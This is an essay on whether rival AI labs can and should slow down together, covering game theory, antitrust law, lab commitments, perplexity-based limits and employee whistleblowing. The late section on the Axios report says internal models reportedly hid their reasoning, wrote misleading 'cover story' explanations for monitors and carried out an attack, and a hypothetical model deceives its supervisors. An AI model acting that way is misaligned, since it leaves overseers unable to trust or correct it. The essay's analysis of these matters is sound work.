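Both companies also had selfish reasons to pause, because their models had caused embarrassing incidents and might cause more. The pauses are therefore stronger evidence that labs can pause than that they would do so over a danger nobody outside had noticed. Still, Anthropic's commitments about competitors did not require it to pause that summer, so a lab can evidently do more alone than it is willing to promise. A lab that now says it can't stop should explain which work it means, for how long, and what it would lose by stopping.

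### Rivals who would race regardless

Carlsmith objects to one argument that each lab should follow the policy it wants every lab to follow. The argument works even if labs can't see what their rivals are doing. If two labs reason in much the same way, whatever leads one to hold back will probably lead the other to hold back as well, so each should choose as though it were choosing for both. Carlsmith replies that some developers say they will charge ahead whatever anyone else does. Their decisions aren't linked to Anthropic's in this way, so Anthropic can't choose for them.

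The prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report can test this. Two labs get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race, and a lab that races alone gets 4 while the other gets 0. Let *a* be the chance that the rival holds back if we do, and *b* the chance that it holds back if we race. We can expect 3*a* from holding back and 1 + 3*b* from racing, so holding back is better if:

`a − b > 1/3`

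If the rival will race regardless, *a* and *b* are both 0, and Carlsmith is right that the argument fails. If *a* is 80% and *b* is 20%, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing only 1.6. The labs' choices can be linked because the labs reason similarly or because they watch and copy each other. In the experiment, a rival's Unsafe move was associated with a rise of about 20 percentage points in the chance of choosing Unsafe, for a player who would otherwise choose it half the time. If labs responded only that strongly, racing would still have the higher expected payoff in this game. But these payoffs don't include the danger to everyone else.

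The objection therefore has to be made separately for each rival. Even a developer who says he will never slow down may not mean it, because he gains if his rivals believe him and give up.

Racing can still be harmful even if a rival would race regardless. The rival's determination shows only that holding back won't change his mind. Similarly, a drunk driver who ignores everyone's example doesn't make it acceptable for others to drive drunk. Carlsmith doesn't claim otherwise, and he thinks Anthropic should be extremely vigilant about how much its own work adds to the risk of catastrophe.

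A rival that refuses to slow down also matters less if it is far behind. Suppose three leading labs would each slow down if the other two did, but a fourth, ten months behind, never would. If the three can trust one another, they could spend most of those ten months on safety before the fourth caught up.

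## What must competing developers do to bring about mutual restraint?

Suppose three labs would each slow down if the other two did. All three may still keep racing, even if each does the best it can given what the others are doing. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), the philosopher and law professor Donald Regan explained how this can happen. In his example, two men, Whiff and Poof, each have a button and must decide separately whether to push it. Each outcome is scored by how good it is for everyone, so the two men have no conflicting interests.

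| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes, so the result is 6. If Whiff alone had pushed, the result would have been 0, so he did the best he could given what Poof did. The same is true of Poof. Each has met a duty to produce the best result he can, but they would have got 10 if both had pushed.

Whether Whiff should push depends on how likely he thinks Poof is to push. If he puts that probability at *p*, he expects 10*p* from pushing and 6(1 − *p*) from not pushing, so he should push if *p* is above 37.5%. Two people who want the same thing can therefore end up with 6 instead of 10 just because each is 70% sure that the other won't push.

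Regan argued that a moral theory can't solve this problem if it judges people only by their acts. It also has to tell them how to approach each other. He proposed that each person should be willing to cooperate with whoever else is willing, find out who those people are, and do his part in the best plan open to them given how everyone else will behave. If Poof is willing to cooperate, he and Whiff both push their buttons. If Poof is determined not to push, Whiff doesn't push either, because that would make things worse.

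If a lab that slows down alone merely lets a less careful rival take the lead, then slowing down is like pushing the button. Regan would ask a lab to look for rivals who would slow down too, but not to slow down alone. A lab that has never looked for such rivals can't claim that it had no choice but to keep racing.

Two labs that are willing to pause could each promise to do so if the other does, and both could keep their promises forever without pausing. Anthropic made an offer of this kind in June 2026, which Felstead (2026) quotes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. If other developers near the frontier verifiably slowed down or paused, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as well. Labs need a way to start pausing together so that none has to go first, such as a fixed date or a third party who starts the pause once enough of them have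 signed.

### A duty to become a group

Rival labs have no shared board and no way to vote, so they can't decide anything as a group. It may therefore seem that they can't have a duty to slow down together, and that no single lab can have that duty either, because none can fulfil it alone. This objection relies on the principle that "ought implies can".

Virginia Held's train passengers, who could restrain an attacker only by acting together, are in a similar position. In a 2013 paper on "collectivization duties", Stephanie Collins explains how such people can be to blame for not organising themselves. She accepts that only agents can have duties, and that "ought implies can", meaning that agents can have duties only to do what they are able to do. But each person can take steps towards forming a group that can make decisions, and once the group exists, it can have a duty to act. If a car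 rolls into a canal and it takes five people to pull it out, each bystander has a duty to ask who will help and to answer if somebody else asks, but not to pull the car out alone.

A weaker form of the objection is that a lab can't make its rivals respond. According to Collins, though, the duty is only to take steps that have a reasonable chance of working without unreasonable sacrifice. A lab can therefore be to blame for keeping quiet or ignoring an offer, but not for a rival's refusal.

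Labs are also much better placed to coordinate than strangers are. There are only a few at the frontier, many of their leaders used to work together, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. They can already talk to each other, but they lack a way to make decisions that bind them all.

### What a lab can do or fail to do

Regan's and Collins's arguments suggest five duties that outsiders can check.

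| Duty | A lab meets it if | A lab breaches it if |
|---|---|---|
| **Make a conditional commitment** | It says publicly what it would stop, and which rivals would have to do the same | It says only that it would welcome a slowdown |
| **Let others verify** | Outsiders can inspect its training and internal use of models, and publish what they find | Rivals have only its word |
| **Share evidence of danger** | It promptly tells rivals and governments about failures that could happen to them too | It keeps such failures quiet to protect its business |
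| **Support binding rules** | It backs a law that would restrict its own work | It praises regulation but opposes each bill without proposing a better one |
| **Lobby consistently** | Its lobbyists and political money support what its leaders say | They work against it |

A commitment that rivals can check gives them reason to raise their estimate of *p*. Evidence of danger makes winning the race look less attractive. Binding rules are meant for developers who would never cooperate willingly. A lab that lobbies against its own public position gives rivals good reason to ignore that position.

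### How far does antitrust law get in the way?

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. His concern is reasonable, because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically. Standard examples include agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

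Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding for contracts would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called this an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, since the risk is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But the labs would first face years of litigation and the threat of triple damages.

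The legal risk depends on how the labs design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks the scheme carries little risk if each lab decides for itself under public pressure, but a great deal if the labs sign a formal agreement. A version in which each lab separately hires the same auditor falls in between. But the features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, notification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

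Even a public offer may carry some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, of inviting its main rival to collude by describing its pricing plans on a call with investors. An offer to pause for safety is very different from an offer to raise prices, but it might still worry a cautious lawyer.

Antitrust law doesn't stop a lab from letting evaluators in, publishing evidence of danger or slowing down unilaterally. American courts also generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition between them. If Congress required developers to stop at a certain threshold, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Antitrust law is therefore a fair excuse for not signing a private agreement to pause, but for almost nothing else in the table.

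Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, so a lab that blames antitrust law should be able to say whether it asked. The department and the FTC have also opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect joint safety work by AI labs.

### What have the labs offered to do?

The oldest conditional commitment is OpenAI's promise in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building human-level AI, and to help it instead. The charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

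OpenAI's clause is a public promise to make a large sacrifice, and few companies have made anything like it. But it takes effect when a rival is about to win, whereas mutual restraint requires labs to slow down well before then. In a close race, every lab can claim to be in front, and by late 2026 more than one company might have claimed an even chance of success within two years. OpenAI appears never to have invoked the clause.

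Anthropic's June offer is closer to what mutual restraint needs, because it depends on what rivals do and requires verification. Anthropic also recognised that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who judges. But the passages Felstead quotes don't settle these points, and in saying "we expect that we would", Anthropic predicts its behaviour without promising it.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic still wants a pause. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the last two would apply to a pause that included those states. Mowshowitz has asked him whether he would want a pause if everyone took part. Until he answers, a rival ready to accept the June offer couldn't be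 sure it still stood.

Hundreds of employees made their own appeal by signing the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They can't commit their employers to anything, but each lab can see from the public list of names that people elsewhere in the industry also want to slow down. Two months later, Amodei used the title phrase in his essay and linked to the letter's website.

Amodei's essay proposes slowing progress but rules out halting it. He sets out three steps, which needn't happen in strict order: companies let in outside evaluators, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first, because it could do that alone.

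Amodei also thinks the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. A lab that held this view would have refused to pause even if it fully trusted its rivals. This complicates the usual explanation, which Felstead gives, that the pause failed because no lab could be confident the others would follow. We can therefore learn little from the failure about whether labs that do want to slow down can agree to do so.

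### Letting outsiders check

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment about pace. Under his plan, a team from an outside organisation such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would work inside a lab with access like an employee's. It would check whether the lab follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.

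Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Even if the labs give them less access than promised, as Mowshowitz believes, partial access still matters for mutual restraint. A rival who doesn't believe Anthropic may believe an evaluator with no stake in the company, as long as Anthropic can't stop the evaluator from reporting broken promises.

All the main American labs then agreed to some outside checking. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

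The Accord had no firm timetable until the companies met officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of December. Each is also to announce by then how it will keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By the end of January 2027, minimum standards for these controls are due, and an independent committee of each board should have met to review compliance.

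The Accord's main achievement is to include Meta and xAI, which had said less than OpenAI and Anthropic about slowing down. Because it sets dates, outsiders can at least see which companies miss them. But its measures don't limit how fast any company develops AI, and each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the law sets accounting standards and punishes auditors who help to conceal fraud. The White House's involvement also doesn't protect the companies from antitrust law if they later agree to pause. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had fixed prices, although they argued that officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it.

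### A common measure of progress

To agree on a limit, labs first have to agree on what to measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure and published his company's own figures. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs should track how well their models predict text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

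`log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n`

A lower score means better predictions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports several of OpenAI's scores and the abilities that came with them. The middle column converts each score into the typical probability the model gives to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses the usual natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI reports |
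|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Pachocki expects major new abilities but doesn't know which |

Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to cross a common limit until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. The proposal outlines a conditional commitment, but he gave no initial limit or date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He warned that AI could greatly speed up its own development as soon as 2027, so the labs may not have long to choose a limit.

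A lab can estimate perplexity before a large training run finishes, which is a clear advantage because people often discover new abilities only afterwards. Perplexity also captures progress that a limit on computing power would miss. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks this makes it better than computing power alone, because labs are learning to do more with the same number of chips.

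The scores aren't yet comparable between companies. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with the logarithms adding up to −800 for each. If the first splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,250, their scores are 0.80 and 0.64. The second would seem to have passed Pachocki's danger zone even though it is no better than the first. Labs could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to use the same test passages and make sure no model had seen them in training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also doubts that labs' scores are comparable.

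A bigger problem is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they came out almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was much more capable because OpenAI had improved the later stages of training, especially for reasoning. So if labs had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's score, they could probably have built almost everything up to GPT-5.2 without breaking the agreement. They would also need a limit on abilities, which may be what Pachocki means by "other measurements".

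Even so, OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the figures, because they show rivals how far along it is. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs or explain why the measure is bad. He says Anthropic prefers tests of ability but hasn't named a specific alternative. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman has taken staff through three pacing proposals discussed in the industry. The article says OpenAI will probably find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

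### Binding rules and lobbying

On 30 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published proposals for wider limits. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* adds that these limits could rise as safety methods improved, and that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

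Amodei asked for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists his five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Companies would have to wait before using new models to help build the next ones, and regulators could block unsafe models. He wants companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it. Government-approved testers would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

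As written, Amodei's plan meets the duty to support binding rules better than OpenAI's does, because he specifies what a law should require of his own company. Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that risk assessments alone would restrain a company that wanted to game them. He says Anthropic has written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another as its real policy.

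Developers' past lobbying is a better test of their support for mutual restraint than their proposals are, and the record is mixed. In 2023 Altman told the Senate that the government should license powerful AI models. A year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models test them and plan for catastrophes. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

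A lab can oppose one bill without hypocrisy if it has a better one in mind, and there is a reasonable case for national rules. But a lab that prefers a federal law has to work for one. Brockman has been a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws. The group campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety act. Brockman gave the money as an individual, and he may since have changed his mind. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. With Democrats about to control Congress and Trump opposed to broad restrictions, the labs will soon have real bills to support or resist.

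Labs can do less about China, since they can't negotiate for their governments. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in September American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, but that it wasn't yet operating in mid-November. A lab can still make such a channel more useful by quickly telling its government about incidents and letting officials pass the warnings on.

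### Is calling for a slowdown cheap talk?

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it requires no sacrifice and doesn't bind the sender. Cheap talk can still be believable if the sender has no reason to lie. Whiff has no reason to lie, because if he doesn't intend to push his button, he doesn't want Poof to push his either. A lab may have a reason to lie, because even in the assurance game, a lab that plans to race gains if its rival holds back. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a promise to cooperate therefore proves nothing in such a game, even though both players would be better off if they cooperated. Steps that require a sacrifice or are easy to check are more convincing than promises.

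Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic's latest steps are neither. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its postponed training run or will see the new one, and Anthropic decides when it is ready to start. It had already disclosed the delay to investors in October as a business risk. It also released new models ten days after Amodei's first essay and again ten days before its shares began trading. The blog had earlier dismissed the June offer as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

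These are good reasons to want evaluators to confirm the delay, but not to think that Anthropic invented it. As Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Amodei also says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position too. Both companies are describing their own sacrifices, but these steps at least require giving up more than writing an essay does.

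A lab can also reply that when restraint would fail if it acted alone, it should offer to hold back on the condition that others do too. Someone who supports higher taxes needn't pay extra voluntarily, since one person's money won't build a hospital. Similarly, a lab can consistently keep building while it asks for rules that would slow everyone down. This reply is sound, but it covers only restraint that depends on what rivals do. It doesn't excuse a lab for skipping tests of its own models, or for racing harder than it must to keep its place.

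The offer also has to be one that others could accept. If a lab will slow down only when every developer in every country does, a single refusal frees it from its commitment. It would do better to follow Regan and name the few rivals whose restraint would make its own worthwhile, and say what it would do if those rivals alone agreed. The lab loses little if they refuse, so making such an offer deserves only modest praise, but a lab that wants mutual restraint has hardly any excuse for not making one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published an offer that names the rivals, the threshold and the date.

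Other critics think these appeals are more than empty talk. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, suggests that Amodei's warnings conveniently crush his competition by inviting heavy regulation. His principles apply only near the frontier, so they would spare most small companies. But a rule that slows every leading lab equally tends to preserve their ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead. Rivals could reasonably ask that someone other than Anthropic or OpenAI set the thresholds.

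## When must employees warn the public, refuse work or resign?

Employees usually know before anyone else whether a lab is keeping its promises to hold back. An employee who thinks her lab is endangering people can keep quiet, object inside the company, warn outsiders, refuse a task or resign. Philosophers have written most about whistleblowing, which means revealing a danger or wrong to outsiders without the organisation's permission.

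### Two theories of whistleblowing

The business ethicist Richard De George set out the standard theory in the early 1980s, in response to the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and burn when another car hit it from behind. He thought an employee may go public if three conditions hold:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public.
2. She has told her immediate superior.
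3. If that achieved nothing, she has tried every other channel in the company, up to the board.

She has a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial person.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

In "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996), the engineering ethicist Michael Davis objected that this treats the whistleblower as a bystander who might rescue someone. Whistleblowers have usually helped make the thing they complain about, and they seldom prevent the harm. Davis discusses Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. After the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven, Boisjoly told a presidential commission how his company had overruled its engineers.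 It was too late to save the crew, but most people think he was right to testify.

Davis's theory bases the duty to speak out on the employee's own part in the wrong. She must reveal what she knows if she works for the organisation voluntarily, it is doing something seriously wrong, and her work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks out. She must also have good grounds for believing this, but she doesn't need to expect that speaking out will succeed.

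Suppose a pretraining researcher has test results showing that a new model deceives its supervisors. Her managers and the board have overruled her, and she doubts that anyone outside will act either. De George would let her go public but not require it, because her doubt means that his fifth condition isn't met. Davis would require it. If the lab's office manager came across the same results instead, and a regulator was eager to see them, De George could require him to speak. Davis probably wouldn't, since the office manager contributes so little to the model.

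De George's fifth condition is too lenient on the researcher if it excuses her whenever success is unlikely. Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that her warning would lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Her warning would then save 8,000 lives in expectation, which is worth losing a job for. But if a small chance of success can count as "good reason" when the stakes are this high, De George will often agree with Davis about AI.

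Davis's theory also has a gap. If the researcher publishes her results and goes back to training the model, she is still contributing to the wrong, so his reasoning seems to support a duty to stop as well as a duty to speak. She should refuse to help carry out a particular decision she thinks is wrong, such as a release, and she should leave if she thinks the whole project is wrong and her own work makes it no safer.

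Neither theory was written for companies whose chief executives publicly warn that their products could kill everyone. Telling these executives that AI is dangerous achieves little. Outsiders can learn more from specific facts that the lab hasn't published, such as a failed test, a breach of its own safety policy, or a gap between what its leaders say in private and in public.

### Exit and voice

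The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people unhappy with an organisation can leave it ("exit") or try to change it ("voice"). The table applies this to an employee who thinks her lab is acting dangerously.

| | What it can achieve | What it may cost her |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | Nothing beyond the good her work does | Nothing at first, but more of the blame |
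| **Object inside the lab** | A changed decision, because she knows the details | Influence, promotion or her job |
| **Warn the public while employed** | Public attention, because she still has access | Her job, and perhaps a lawsuit |
| **Refuse a task** | A delay until someone else does it | A bad review, a transfer or her job |
| **Resign quietly** | The loss of her labour to the lab | Her pay, unvested shares and access |
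| **Resign and say why** | The same, plus a public warning | The same, plus other labs' goodwill |

Refusal works best when few people can do the task. In 2018 nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed to win sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed it.

Hirschman thought managers listen more to people who could leave. But he also saw that people who stay to object can lose their influence. Officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside President Johnson's administration came to play the part of official dissenter. This role eased their consciences, but it made their objections predictable and easy to discount. Safety researchers at an AI lab could end up in the same position.

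He noticed another trap for people whose organisation is doing harm that nobody can escape, even by leaving. The worse the harm gets, the more convinced they become that they have to stay to prevent something worse. An employee can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her leave.

### Rotblat's quiet exit

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Hitler would get one first. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, and he asked to leave.

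In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled that security officers then accused him of planning to give secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that the charge was false but agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They heard that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland.

Rotblat left without openly voicing his objections, and the project carried on as before. He had asked other scientists why they stayed. Most said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some wanted to wait until the war with Japan was over, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers. If he had been free to explain himself, he might have persuaded a few of them, though wartime secrecy was a strong excuse for keeping quiet.

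Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project mattered more later than it did at the time. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. People listened to him partly because he had left the project. An employee who considers only the immediate effects of resigning may therefore underestimate how much it could matter.

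### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he refused, at the risk of losing nearly $2 million in shares he already owned. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms.

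William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's safety teams, received similar terms. He writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that the company kept the terms secret from current staff and refused to negotiate. He had planned to leave mostly quietly, to avoid making trouble for colleagues who wanted to stay, but the terms destroyed his trust in the company and he spoke out.

Unlike a duty to protect trade secrets, non-disparagement terms forbid criticism even when it reveals nothing confidential. People who signed OpenAI's terms have a partial excuse for their silence, because the company was threatening to take away pay they had already earned. The excuse is weaker for someone who thought many lives depended on what she knew. OpenAI's leaders have less excuse for imposing the terms, which stopped the people who knew most about the company's safety from discussing it.

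In June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop applying such terms to criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against people who go public when other channels fail. They accepted that staff should use the anonymous channel first if an adequate one exists. This resembles De George's third condition, except that they don't expect anyone to exhaust channels that don't work.

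Saunders compares himself to a physicist on the Manhattan Project and hopes he would have resigned as Rotblat did. He proposes eight principles for people in a race, including seeking broad and legitimate authority for risky decisions, writing down what would make you stop racing, and noticing when you can no longer uphold your principles. The warning signs that you can't are that managers keep you in the dark, isolate you from power, don't correct bad decisions or don't seriously consider alternatives. He finds it hard to know what to do then, but thinks "the safest default option is to just leave".

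Resigning is safe in that it ends a person's contribution to something she can't judge or control, so it is good advice for someone doing capabilities work. It is less clearly safe for someone whose job is to stop bad releases, because her absence may also be dangerous.

### Two resignations in 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI and other crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, at Anthropic and elsewhere. The letter drew a lot of attention, but it named no decision that the company had got wrong and gave regulators nothing to investigate. Sharma may have had nothing specific to report. If so, neither De George nor Davis would say that he owed the public more.

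Jacob Coxon made more specific charges when he resigned in early September. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. In a post on X, he accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and wrote that neither of his employers was acting responsibly. He warned of superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire real power. He also proposed that the main American labs agree on a slower pace, Rediff reports.

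Such resignations had become common, Nolan notes, though most earlier critics had left OpenAI. This time, two people still working at Anthropic publicly confirmed part of the warning. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about the danger, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

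Coxon's post therefore comes closer to meeting De George's fourth condition than it would have alone. He published no documents, and a reader could have dismissed him as a newcomer who had misread the company. Two of its senior safety researchers were much harder to dismiss. Hirschman at first stressed that exit weakens voice, but he revised this view after 1989, when the flight of East Germans to the West encouraged those who stayed to protest. Coxon's exit seems to have had a similar effect on Hubinger and Marks.

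Hubinger and Marks also showed that an employee can warn the public without resigning. They had seniority and an employer that had already admitted the danger, so they risked less than a junior engineer at a more secretive lab would. They endorsed Coxon's account of the danger, but that doesn't commit them to his view that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly. If they believe their work makes catastrophe less likely, they can stay without being inconsistent. If they came to share his view of the company, then by Davis's reasoning they would need to explain why they still help it.

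It is unclear whether the warning changed anything. A week later, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote in *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (2026), which also argues for her own bills, that it had "sent shockwaves through Washington." Amodei published his call for a slower pace within days. But President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax, and the Speaker of the House said Congress couldn't rush.

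Coxon's influence is hard to separate from that of the July break-outs. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several bills, most of which lawmakers had introduced or announced before he resigned. He probably drew attention to a cause that lawmakers had already taken up. That effect is modest, though larger than most people achieve by leaving a job, and he could hardly have counted on it beforehand.

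### The staff who talked to Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said the models were far more capable than anything on sale and were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" explanations for the people monitoring them.

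Some staff thought researchers could fix the problems, some wanted to keep the models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several said they feared executives would put profit before safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic is right about internal models, because a lab can use an unreleased model to speed up its research, and unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. So an employee who refuses to help with a release but keeps training the model for internal use may not reduce the danger much.

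Two dozen independent complaints are stronger evidence than one. But the sources were anonymous, some worked outside the companies, and alarmed people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The report is evidence of a serious dispute at both labs, but it doesn't establish how many of their thousands of employees take each side.

Anonymity protected the sources but also prevented anyone from questioning them. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Unlike an unnamed source, a sworn witness with test results could meet De George's fourth condition. Whether staff are willing to testify depends partly on what happens to people who do.

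The precedents are discouraging. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and this uncertainty may be enough to deter her former colleagues from objecting. *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), a press release from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, contains an allegation that Meta fired two employees who had helped a Senate inquiry.

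### What the law protected in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for frontier labs. Its whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company.

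Those rules would probably not have covered Coxon, because his job was to make models more capable. They also leave out contractors and anyone who goes to a journalist, as the sources for the Axios report did. An older California law protects all employees who report illegal activity or refuse to take part in it. But training a dangerous model is usually legal, so a researcher who refuses to train one has no protection under either law.

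The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who report a breach to their company or to the authorities. They can go public if the authorities don't act in time, if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if an official report has little chance of success. This last condition treats a small chance of success through official channels as a reason to allow public disclosure, whereas De George thought that a small chance of success weakens the duty to speak publicly.

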